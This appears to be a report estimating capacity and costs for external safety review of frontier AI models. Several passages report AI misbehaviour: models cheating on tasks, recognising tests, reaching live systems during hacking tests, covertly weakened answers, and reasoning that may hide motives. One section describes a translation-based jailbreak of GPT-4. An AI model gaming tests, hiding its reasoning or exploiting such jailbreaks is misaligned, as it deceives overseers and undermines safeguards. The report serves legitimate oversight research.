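| South Korea | over 30 | unknown | unknown | no credible figure | before August 2026, *AI Safety Institute Landscape* |
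| Singapore | unknown | unknown | unknown | S$10m a year | same page as South Korea |
| Canada | unknown | unknown | unknown | C$50m over five years | same page as South Korea |
| India | unknown | unknown | unknown | 200m rupees, period unclear | same page as South Korea |
| Australia, China, France, Germany, Japan | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | no reliable figure |

One can estimate the number of full-time reviewers by multiplying the number of technical staff by the share of their time that goes into reviewing frontier models. One full-time reviewer equals one working year spent building, running and interpreting tests for these reviews, or checking safety cases, so two people who each spend half their time on this work count as one.

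The share is an assumption, as there are no published figures on how staff divide their time. The central estimate uses 40% for the UK, the US and the EU. This would be right if 60% of technical staff worked in teams that test models and they spent two-thirds of their time on reviews. The low estimate uses 25%, which corresponds to half the staff spending half their time on reviews. The high estimate uses 70%, which counts most research on testing methods as reviewing.

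The number of technical staff is also uncertain. The estimates use 100, 100 and 120 people for AISI; 20, 30 and 50 for CAISI; 20, 30 and 40 for the EU's unit; and 40, 80 and 150 for the other countries together. Staff in the other countries are assumed to spend a smaller share of their time on reviews (none, one-eighth and one-third) because most of those countries lack early access to the leading models.

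| Full-time reviewers | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 25 | 40 | 84 |
| United States (CAISSI only) | 5 | 12 | 35 |
| EU | 5 | 12 | 28 |
| Other countries | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 35 | 74 | 197 |

Governments therefore probably have the equivalent of about 75 full-time reviewers of frontier models, with a plausible range of 35 to 200. This excludes the National Security Agency's testers. The low and high figures assume that everything is unfavourable or favourable at once, so the true number is more likely to be near the middle.

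AISI accounts for more than half of the central estimate of 74 reviewers. If OpenAI and Anthropic withheld their new models from it, only about 34 government reviewers would be able to examine those models before release. A full review needs eight skills, and dividing the 74 evenly among them would leave about nine people for each, spread across a dozen or so governments.

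## How many reviewers private and non-profit evaluators have

Private and non-profit evaluators probably have slightly fewer full-time reviewers than governments, and a handful of organisations do most of the publicly reported work. OpenAI and Anthropic usually name at least some of their outside evaluators in system cards, the documents in which developers report their tests of a new model. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues noted that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessment without naming the assessors, and that Meta and xAI were less consistent about using outsiders. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), third-party evaluators tested refusals on an early version of the model, but the card's description of the release process does not name them. A count based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's cards therefore misses any organisation that works only for other developers.

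### The names in the system cards

Two system cards from September 2026 together name at least seven private testers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results from Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and Gray Swan, as well as from AISI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. METR, Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and Gray Swan tested the model, though Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself.

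Several of these organisations also worked on earlier models. METR tested Mythos 5 for Anthropic in June and had assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 the year before. OpenAI also used Apollo for GPT-5.6, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes biology tests of a model from the same family. Irregular also works for Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that Irregular helped write 23 private hacking challenges for one developer's 2025 card.

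| Organisation | Field | Models it has tested |
|---|---|---|
| METR | automation of AI research | GPT-5, Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 |
| Apollo Research | deception and sabotage | GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra |
| SecureBio | biology | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra |
| Irregular | hacking ability | GPT-6 Astra, several Claude models |
| Gray Swan | attacks on safeguards and on AI agents | GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1 |
| Trajectory Labs | attacks on cyber safeguards | Fable 5.1 |
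| 10a Labs | attacks on cyber safeguards | Fable 5.1 |

Frontier Design Group worked with Anthropic on an exercise that paired five PhD-level biologists with AI specialists. OpenAI and Anthropic both use a test from Dyno Therapeutics in which the model predicts whether altered versions of a harmless virus's shell will assemble properly.

Some evaluators outside the seven also have relevant skills. Brundage and colleagues mention Transluce, which emphasises white-box evaluation, and FAR.AI and Haize Labs, which test safeguards. EquiStamp builds cyber security tests. Only two of the AI Evaluator Forum's eight founding members, METR and SecureBio, are in the table, so membership is a poor guide to who tests new models. The other founders include the research organisation RAND, a Princeton University group, and AVERI, where Brundage works.

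### Risks that depend on one or two teams

Anthropic names only one private evaluator of Mythos 5.1's ability to automate AI research, METR. OpenAI describes five tests of GPT-6 Astra in this area and ran all of them itself. It relied on Apollo and AISI to test for deception and sabotage.

SecureBio is especially important for biology. It tested GPT-6 Astra and helped develop all three automated tests that Anthropic used to judge whether Mythos 5.1 could help someone make a known biological weapon. If SecureBio has overlooked a way a model could help, the developers of both models may overlook it too.

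Even fewer reviewers cover chemistry. Anthropic asked chemistry experts to rate Mythos 5.1's help with weapons on a scale from 0 to 4. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third found it a very weak assistant and gave it 0. With so few raters, the disagreement is hard to interpret.

Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that every signatory of the EU code must assess, but Anthropic names no outside evaluator when describing its main test for this risk. In the test, a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training ran influence campaigns on simulated social media. The model scored close to the maximum, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated users rather than people.

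Cyber safeguards are better covered. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's safeguards, 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts, and Gray Swan used an automated attacker. This work resembles penetration testing, in which companies hire people to break into their systems, so these organisations can presumably recruit from a large profession.

A mistake by one supplier can affect several developers. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models reached other organisations' live systems during hacking tests. The Next Web reports that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, which had left the test systems connected to the internet. OpenAI disclosed that its models had also reached the public internet during an Irregular test that was supposed to be isolated. Gray Swan made a smaller mistake in results for earlier Anthropic cards, where runs labelled "without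 thinking" had let the model reason before answering.

### Staff and funding

Brundage and colleagues estimate that METR has about 21 to 50 staff and Apollo about 15 to 20. They estimate that the whole field, including government institutes, has only a few hundred full-time employees who focus on frontier AI. Several of the co-authors work at METR, Apollo or Transluce, so they should know the field well, although the range for METR is wide.

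Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *SecureBio AI* that SecureBio's AI team tripled its headcount in 2025. The new staff strengthened the team's expertise in virology, machine learning, software engineering and policy, so not all of them run tests. These figures date from January 2026 and may already be too low.

The Frontier Model Forum also says that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. Its members may have a motive to say this, because the EU code excuses a company that looked for a qualified evaluator but could not appoint one. But Brundage and colleagues, who want much more outside review, also describe the field as small, so the claim is probably true.

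Evaluators get most of their money from philanthropists and AI developers. METR and SecureBio are non-profits, while Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs as contractors. Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) argued that there was little incentive to build tests or pay for them because most testing was voluntary. The EU code should increase demand by requiring signatories to use external evaluators, but its exceptions limit the effect.

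### Why the work is expensive and uneven

Developers need testers most in the weeks before a release, and releases can fall close together. Anthropic published its September card on the 1st, and OpenAI published its card on the 3rd. Gray Swan contributed to both, so its work for the two companies probably overlapped. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers also use outsiders to add capacity during intensive testing, when other developers may want the same people.

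An evaluator can therefore have enough staff for a year's reviews but too few for a particular month. Suppose it has eight testers, and each review occupies all of them for three weeks. It could complete 17 reviews a year if developers submitted their models at even intervals. If two models arrived in the same three weeks, it would have to refuse one or give each half the usual hours.

Testers can do most of their work between releases, because most of it is building new tests. Apollo estimated in 2024 that running tests was often only about 10% of the total effort and cost. Developing one good set of tests could take a small research team several months full-time. The team has to work out what a dangerous ability would look like, write tasks that measure it, check that the tasks are solvable, and decide what a given score means.

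The cost per review depends on how long a test stays useful. If a test takes *b* hours to build and *r* hours to run, and it is useful for *k* models, each review needs

*b*/*k* + *r* hours.

If a test takes 900 hours to build and 100 hours to run, each review averages 200 hours when the test lasts for nine models, 400 when it lasts for three, and 1,000 when it works for only one.

Tests are quickly becoming too easy for new models. OpenAI retired two cyber security tests because models did too well on them for the scores to be informative. GPT-6 Astra then scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, though OpenAI thinks exposure to past flaws during training may have inflated the score. The model also solved 20 of the 22 challenges in one of Irregular's sets.

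Harder cyber tests can be expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, told Axios that someone had asked his company for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. He said EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, the information for a test with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, not counting the work of writing the tasks. One frontier AI company dismissed the concern and told Canal that its model could search the open internet for new vulnerabilities.

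Cheaper methods have drawbacks. OpenAI built a version of ExploitBench from flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after GPT-6 Astra's knowledge cutoff. Nobody had to buy these flaws, but later models may learn about them in training, and the test doesn't measure whether a model can find an unknown flaw. OpenAI also had GPT-6 Astra attack a real browser and a real operating system while experts supervised it and checked the results. This does test the search for unknown flaws, but if a model finds nothing, the experts can't tell whether it missed a flaw or there was none within reach.

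Axios also reports that larger tests use more and more computing power. Better models can partly offset this. Irregular estimated that each successful solution by GPT-6 Astra cost about a third as much as one by GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token. That saving applies to tasks of fixed difficulty, but evaluators have to keep making tasks harder.

### What evaluators can demand

Evaluators usually negotiate a confidential contract with each developer. The contract sets what the evaluators may test, what access they get and what they may publish. When METR assessed GPT-5, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication. METR noted that no other report on its website had required such approval.

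A developer can also decide which comparisons an evaluator can make. Apollo had only three days to test GPT-6 Astra and had never had access to the written reasoning of Astra's immediate predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. So Apollo had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5 to judge whether Astra noticed more often that it was being tested. An evaluator with more bargaining power would presumably have insisted on seeing Sol's reasoning.

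Still, evaluators do publish unwelcome findings. SecureBio reported that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. In the same report, it thanked OpenAI for the chance to test the model and said it looked forward to more work with developers. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that attackers' use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. OpenAI's own card includes Apollo's view that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about its alignment, because the model often recognised the test and the testing period was short.

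These examples suggest that dependence on developers limits what evaluators can examine more than it changes what they conclude. But outsiders see only published findings. If an evaluator softened a report to keep a client, or a developer stopped working with a critic, there might be no public sign of it.

Evaluators have some choice about whom to work for, because demand for their time exceeds supply. Brundage and colleagues say that evaluators choose projects partly by how risky the system is and how much they expect to learn. An evaluator therefore has a reason to turn down a job with poor access, since it would teach them less, but the model may then get no outside test for the risk they would have examined.

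### Whether large audit firms could enter

Large audit and consulting firms could add many reviewers, but mainly to check a company's practices. They know how to request records, interview staff and test whether a company follows its own procedures. Conventional security audits are a mature business, and some leading AI developers already buy them. Methods for checking AI-specific protections, such as those against theft of a model's weights, are much less developed.

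These firms mostly lack experience getting the best performance from a frontier model and designing tests for deception or weapons-related abilities. They could hire people with these skills, but hiring them from METR or SecureBio would not change the total number of qualified reviewers. Joint teams are more promising. Deloitte, one of the largest audit and consulting firms, worked with SecureBio and the contractor Signature Science on the virology tasks that Anthropic used for Mythos 5.1.

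Unlike a small evaluator, a large firm could move staff between clients when releases coincide, and it would not depend on any one AI developer for much of its income. But it might also sell other services to a developer whose models it reviews. Brundage and colleagues cite the energy company Enron, which paid its auditor Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. The consulting work gave Andersen a reason to keep Enron happy, and Andersen sometimes audited work it had helped design.

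The history of independent product-testing laboratories suggests that enough demand can eventually produce qualified firms. But regulation was often necessary to get every manufacturer to take part, and the industry's standards took decades to develop. One of Brundage's co-authors works at UL Solutions, a product-testing company, so that industry has at least some interest in reviewing AI models. Large firms will probably remain a small part of the supply of reviewers until they can count on regular work.

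### An estimate of full-time reviewers

The estimates count full-time reviewers in the same way as for governments. They use 21, 35 and 50 staff for METR and 15, 18 and 20 for Apollo, based on the ranges in Brundage and colleagues. They assume 10, 25 and 50 staff each for Irregular, Gray Swan and SecureBio's AI team, and 20, 60 and 150 for all other evaluators together, including Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs, Transluce, FAR.AI, Haize Labs and EquiStamp.

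The share of all staff time spent on reviews is also an assumption. For the five organisations named in the table, it is 25%, 40% and 60%, which leaves time for management, fundraising and general research. For the others, it is 10%, 20% and 30%, because they seem to do less testing of new frontier models.

| Full-time reviewers | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 5 | 14 | 30 |
| Apollo Research | 4 | 7 | 12 |
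| Irregular, SecureBio and Gray Swan | 8 | 30 | 90 |
| Other evaluators | 2 | 12 | 45 |
| Total | 19 | 63 | 177 |

The central estimate implies 188 staff in total. Adding the about 130 technical staff at AISI and its American counterpart gives roughly 320 people, which fits the "few hundred" that Brundage and colleagues estimate for the whole field. This comparison checks only the number of staff, not how they divide their time.

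Private and non-profit evaluators probably have the equivalent of about 60 full-time reviewers, with a plausible range of 20 to 180. Two-thirds of the central figure comes from organisations whose staff numbers are assumed, so this estimate is less reliable than the one for governments. On the central assumptions, SecureBio would have about ten full-time reviewers and Apollo about seven. If either lost three or four in the month before a major release, the developer might have to go without its usual outside test for biology or deception.

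## Academic research groups as reviewers

Many academics have skills that a review needs, but together they probably do only as much frontier-model reviewing as eight full-time reviewers. Most who work on large models study general questions, such as how a model stores knowledge, usually with models that anyone can download or buy. A few groups, such as the Princeton one in the AI Evaluator Forum, are more like the private evaluators.

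### How many groups there are

Nobody keeps a register of academic groups that work on the safety of large models, so their number has to be estimated from their papers. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences, accepted about 740 papers on AI safety in 2025. This count is approximate because it comes from an automated classification of titles and abstracts. If universities led 70% of the papers and an active group gets three accepted a year, about 170 groups work on the evaluation, interpretability, security or alignment of large models. The estimate falls to about 90 groups if universities led 60% and each group gets five papers accepted, and rises to about 300 if they led 80% and each group gets two.

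Counting only university groups that specialise in AI safety gives a much lower figure, about 15 groups with 130 people in 2025. But roughly three-quarters of the safety papers at these conferences have no visible link to the specialised safety organisations or their funders, so a count of specialists leaves out most of the people doing this research.

Few of these groups study what reviewers most need to test. Of the roughly 2,300 safety papers the conferences have accepted since 2019, 28% are about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Only 2% are about testing for dangerous capabilities, and three papers are mainly about biological risk. If papers on safeguards and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) are included, the share that resembles a reviewer's work rises to 23%, or about 40 of the 170 groups.

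Probably no university group could do a full review alone, because that would require all eight skills and access to an unreleased model. Perhaps ten of the 40 (a guess) could do one part, such as testing a released model's safeguards, with their own staff and money.

If each of the 40 groups puts a fifth of one person's working year into testing the newest models, together they supply the equivalent of eight full-time reviewers. The low estimate is one (20 groups and a twentieth of a year each) and the high estimate is 35 (70 groups and half a year each). Eight would add about 6% to the roughly 137 reviewers at governments and private evaluators, and the academic groups would do nearly all of their work after a model's release.

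### What holds academics back

An academic with an ordinary customer account cannot always tell how a model's safeguards are affecting its answers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling the user. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic apologised within about a day and decided to make the limits visible. An academic who tested Fable 5's ability to automate AI research while the limits were hidden could have underestimated the model.

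Fable 5 openly passed cyber security and biology requests to a weaker model, so outsiders could test that safeguard but not Fable 5's own abilities in those areas. Lambert, in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, argues that Anthropic should have created a programme to give academics and non-profit researchers access without the safeguards. That would help, but somebody would have to vet the applicants. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that wider access could strain a company's staff and that outsiders could leak its secrets, though it describes leaks as unlikely.

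Researchers can also lose customer access in the middle of an experiment. In June, Anthropic temporarily cut off all customers from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with a US government order barring access by foreign nationals, DW reported.

Money limits how much academics can test even when they have access. Companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists starting prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, one attempt at a long hacking task that used ten million input tokens and half a million output tokens would cost $100. AISI's 43 runs of its hacking test would cost $4,300 at that rate, and a full review needs many such tests.

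OpenAI offers researchers up to $1,000 in credits, according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. At about $100 per attempt, that would pay for ten attempts. If the model misbehaved in two of them, the 95% confidence interval for its misbehaviour rate would run from about 6% to 51%, which is too wide to conclude much from.

Terms of service create a legal risk. A researcher who tests a safeguard has to send requests that the terms may forbid, and the company may react as it would to a real attacker. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* argues that AI companies often block safety research through restrictive terms or suspend researchers who report flaws. A doctoral student whose account is suspended could lose months of work.

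Confidentiality is a problem mainly for academics who want to see a model before release. Private evaluators can be paid for a confidential report, but academics need publications to get degrees, jobs and grants. If a company insists on approving the results, as OpenAI did with METR's GPT-5 report, a doctoral student cannot safely base a thesis on them.

Academic schedules are also slow compared with the interval between models. A doctorate takes several years. AISI's Challenge Fund, which gives grants of £50,000 to £200,000, is fairly quick for a public funder, but the steps listed in AISI's *Grants* can still take about 12 weeks from application to the start of work. That is as long as the time between the release of Fable 5 and the system card for Fable 5.1. The fund also normally pays in arrears, so a university must first cover salaries and computing itself.

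### How far behind academic tests are

Academics often test models that are well behind the best ones available. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. It scored the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In the median paper, the best model tested was 10.45 points behind the best public model at the time of the test, and the gap was growing by about four points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

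The true gap may be smaller. Most papers do not state when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated the date. Among the 746 papers that did state it and used a model with a score, the median gap was 3.52 points. The papers are also about applied uses of AI, and safety researchers may choose newer models.

Many of the papers would also be poor evidence in a review because only about a fifth of the full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether the model's reasoning mode was on. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or weak elicitation.

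Evidence from medicine suggests that studies use old models more because of researchers' choice of model than because research is slow. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, measured the time between the release of the newest model named in a study and the study's publication. The average grew from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months in mid-2026. Randomised trials, which provide the strongest evidence, typically used a model released 21 months before publication.

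Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that randomised trials were no further behind than other studies when they compared only studies of model families still receiving new versions. That comparison included only 22 randomised trials, so slow research may still contribute to the lag. Of all the trials, 62% had used a family that the developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. The researchers conclude that trials could be more current if they specified the newest model at registration or treated the model as a replaceable part.

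*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) reports a trial of GPT-4 conducted in November and December 2023. Fifty doctors worked on a set of difficult cases, and half of them could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. The doctors with GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, against 74% for those without it, a difference too small to rule out chance. GPT-4 alone scored considerably higher than either group.

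By the time the trial appeared in October 2024, OpenAI had released GPT-4o and a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, so GPT-4's score was no longer a good guide to what doctors could use. The finding that doctors gained little from a model that outperformed them was more durable, because it was partly about the doctors. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) makes the general point that old results can remain sound as a record of what happened, and that researchers need to update only the claims that depend on the current frontier.

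### A flaw that academics found

Academics can also find problems that a developer's own tests missed. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 after about six months of safety work. That October, Yong, Menghini and Bach of Brown University showed in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* that users could bypass its safeguards with an ordinary translation service.

The researchers tested GPT-4 on 520 harmful requests from an existing benchmark, and it complied with fewer than 1% of them in English. They then used Google Translate to translate the requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and to translate GPT-4's answers back into English. For 79% of the requests, at least one of these languages produced an answer that helped with the harmful goal, though the rate for any single language was lower.

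The test of GPT-4 required no special access, little money and no knowledge of the languages used, but somebody had to think of checking whether safety training in English carried over to Zulu. OpenAI released the model with this flaw, though it may have known that the protections were weaker in other languages. Other reviewers could repeat the test on every later model at low cost.

### What companies and funders have tried

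In July 2026, OpenAI announced a programme that will give 100,000 academics free use of its advanced released models through 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). The programme is meant to help scientists make discoveries, not to test the models. OpenAI's safety fellowship gives researchers a stipend, computing support and mentoring, but no access to its internal systems.

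Anthropic lets life scientists and security teams apply, through verification programmes, to use model capabilities that it withholds from ordinary customers. An academic who qualified could test more of what a model can do. However, these programmes cover models it has already released to at least some customers, so they would not support a review before release.

Reformers have tried to remove the legal risk through a safe harbour, a promise by companies not to sue or suspend people who test their models in good faith. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Longpre, Kapoor, Yong and colleagues, proposed this in March 2024, and over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support. Leading AI companies had pledged at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but almost a year later the Federation of American Scientists judged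 that few had done so. Some companies paid for reports of security flaws, but few offered concrete protection to safety researchers.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. CyberScoop explained that it builds partly on the US Justice Department's 2022 decision to stop seeking criminal charges over good-faith security research. The standard protects researchers only if a company adopts it, and it is unclear which frontier developers have done so. Even if every frontier developer adopted it, the standard would not give academics earlier access to models or pay for their tests.

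The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the main public source of computing for American academics. It connects researchers with computers, data and models from government and industry. Its pilot started in January 2024 and has supported over 800 research projects, according to the US National Science Foundation (NSF). In September 2026, NSF established an operations centre to turn the pilot into a permanent service. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) gives the centre's budget as $35 million over five years, to run a national portal, coordinate the suppliers of computing, and train and support users.

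NAIRR could help academics develop tests on models with public weights. But the operations centre's $7 million a year is mainly for running the service, and researchers in every scientific field compete for the computing. The centre also took a year to set up. NSF called for proposals in September 2025, and developers released several generations of models before NSF picked a winner.

The UK has put more money directly into safety research. AISI's Alignment Project received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at an average of about £450,000 each. For comparison, Transformer estimated in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* that Open Philanthropy, then the largest philanthropic funder in the field, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight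 projects in 2024.

Few of these projects will produce reviewers soon. AISI's examples include a Stanford project on making training more predictable and work by economists at Yale and MIT on rules and incentives for AI systems. Such research could eventually make models safer or easier to review, but it does not test any new model. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the fund, and Anthropic also supports it. AISI ran the selection process, which weakens the link between the companies and the grantees, but a grantee who reviewed either company's models should still disclose the grant.

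The funding is also unreliable. In February 2026, AISI promised another round for that summer. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, it now considers a similar programme unlikely this year, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A university cannot easily hire permanent staff with funding that may not be renewed.

### Emergency help or new methods

Academics could serve as a reserve for busy periods. If 40 academics each promised two weeks a year, their 80 weeks would amount to less than two working years and would hardly change the annual total of reviewer time. But if ten of them came in the same fortnight, when two releases coincided, they would more than double an evaluation team of eight.

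Such a reserve would be hard to run for most kinds of testing. Developers rarely announce release dates far in advance, and academics have to teach. They would need contracts, security checks and practice with the testing software before the busy period, or the permanent staff would spend much of that period training them.

Judging a model's answers on chemistry or biology suits academics better, because it mainly requires expertise they already have. Anthropic's three chemistry raters disagreed sharply about Mythos 5.1, and a dozen more raters could have shown whether the low score was an outlier. Each would need only a few days, and somebody else could run the model.

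The case for treating universities mainly as a source of methods is stronger, because a method can help with many reviews, while a week of an academic's testing helps with only one. If academics spend 900 hours building a test that evaluators can use on three models, they save the evaluators 300 hours per review. Academics can also work on questions that no client would pay for, and they train many of the people institutes and evaluators later hire.

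Academic research can support reviews of frontier models only if somebody turns it into a usable test. A paper may come with unreliable software and results for an old model, so evaluators have to fix the software and rerun the experiments on current models. Academics also usually publish their tests, so later models may learn the answers in training. Funders could reduce both problems by paying academics to maintain their tests and to keep some questions private for evaluators.

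## How many reviewer-hours one model takes

A standard review of one frontier model before its release probably takes about 2,800 reviewer-hours. A narrow check of one risk takes about 260, and a full audit takes almost 10,000. These totals could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because reviewers rarely publish the hours they spend. They do publish dates, team sizes and numbers of test runs, which give some basis for an estimate.

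The estimates are based on a 40-hour week and include only reviewers' hours, not those of the developer's staff or study participants.

### Checking the company's evidence

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a check of Anthropic's safety case, took ten weeks, from August 20 to October 28, 2025. A small team asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that METR could see the model's raw reasoning and that no relevant ability had been deliberately hidden through training. The team also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had completed only one interview when it published the review.

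When METR first asked, Anthropic answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave its real motives out of what it writes. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. A reviewer with time for only one round of questions would have accepted the first answer.

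The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), was faster, at three weeks. Anthropic shared a draft of its report on Claude Opus 4.6 on February 11, and METR returned its first review two weeks later. Anthropic then revised the report, and METR sent an updated review on March 4. During the review, METR asked for clarification on more than two dozen points. It saved time by reusing measurements of the model that it had made for other purposes.

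METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It said its confidence rested partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer who works before release doesn't have that evidence and would need more testing to be equally confident.

In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues at METR examined Anthropic's argument that, as of July 15, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. They used only the internal version of the company's August report. The report's misalignment section runs to more than 60 pages, including a long appendix on how Anthropic monitors its own use of the models. METR had taken on the work before Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators, so the three reviewers did not have that access.

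If the three reviewers each spent two full weeks on the review, it took 240 hours. Two weeks is an assumption based on how long METR took to produce its first draft on Opus 4.6.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that a higher risk would have shown up. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic redacted nothing from METR's review. Its feedback led METR to clarify some wording and improve the method in places, but not to change any conclusions.

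A deeper check of a different section took several times as long. METR reviewed the August report's section on automated research as part of an eleven-week project at Anthropic, which also estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at roughly two and a half full-time staff, so the project took about 1,100 hours.

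Reviewing one risk area took perhaps 240 hours from documents alone and 1,100 hours with interviews and internal data. The extra hours were useful only because Anthropic allowed that access. Midway through the project, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, and METR could not have made up for that by working longer.

### Testing hacking ability

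*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* shows how much testing goes into a single risk. It describes two kinds of test that AISI ran. In capture-the-flag challenges, the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The other tests, which AISI calls cyber ranges, simulate attacks on whole networks. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours.

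Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not finish AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck on the range's ordinary computer systems. To find this out, someone had to check where the model failed.

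A month later AISI had to test again because Anthropic had a newer checkpoint of the same model. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the newer checkpoint solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. It also did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AISI had also tested.

Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement well. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten attempts, and about 26% to 88% for six. Testers would need about 40 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%. The success on Cooling Tower is more informative because no model had completed it before.

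Government tests used to be smaller. In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. Soon afterwards, they tested OpenAI's o1 in the same areas except safeguards. A review with that scope would take more work today because models can attempt much longer tasks.

### Larger computing budgets

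AISI found that Mythos Preview kept getting further in the cyber ranges as it used more tokens, up to the limit of 100 million per attempt. AISI expects that a higher limit would have produced better results. A score therefore describes a model at a particular token limit, and a reviewer who sees a model fail at 100 million tokens cannot be sure that it would fail at a billion.

Token budgets have grown considerably. Models had at most 2.5 million tokens per attempt in AISI's easier capture-the-flag challenges and 50 million in the harder ones.

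At Claude Mythos 5.2's starting prices, an attempt that uses 100 million tokens costs about $960 if 5% of them are output. Ten attempts cost $9,600, and the 40 attempts needed for a reliable comparison cost about $38,000. At a billion tokens per attempt, those 40 attempts would cost about $380,000. A university group or small evaluator could not routinely pay these sums, though discounts for repeated input could reduce them and a developer may give reviewers free use of the model.

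An engineer who has set up one attempt can start another 39 with little extra work. Most of the additional labour comes afterwards, when somebody has to find out what the model did.

### Reading transcripts and checking for cheating

No reviewer could read all the transcripts from such a test. If output is again 5% of the tokens, the model writes five million tokens in one attempt at a cyber range, or about 3.75 million words. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take 250 hours. Reviewers therefore have to read samples or search for suspicious passages, and they can miss something either way.

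*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic searched for accidents during its own hacking tests. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude reached live systems. That scan left out a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and the set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first filter flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would have needed more than 150,000 hours.

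Reviewers have to check successful runs closely, because a model may have succeeded by cheating. When METR measured how long a task Opus 4.6 could complete, it found 19 cheating runs, compared with five for Opus 4.5. On another set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. METR had not used the same detection method for both models, so it could not say precisely how much worse the newer one was. A proper comparison would have required rechecking the older model's runs.

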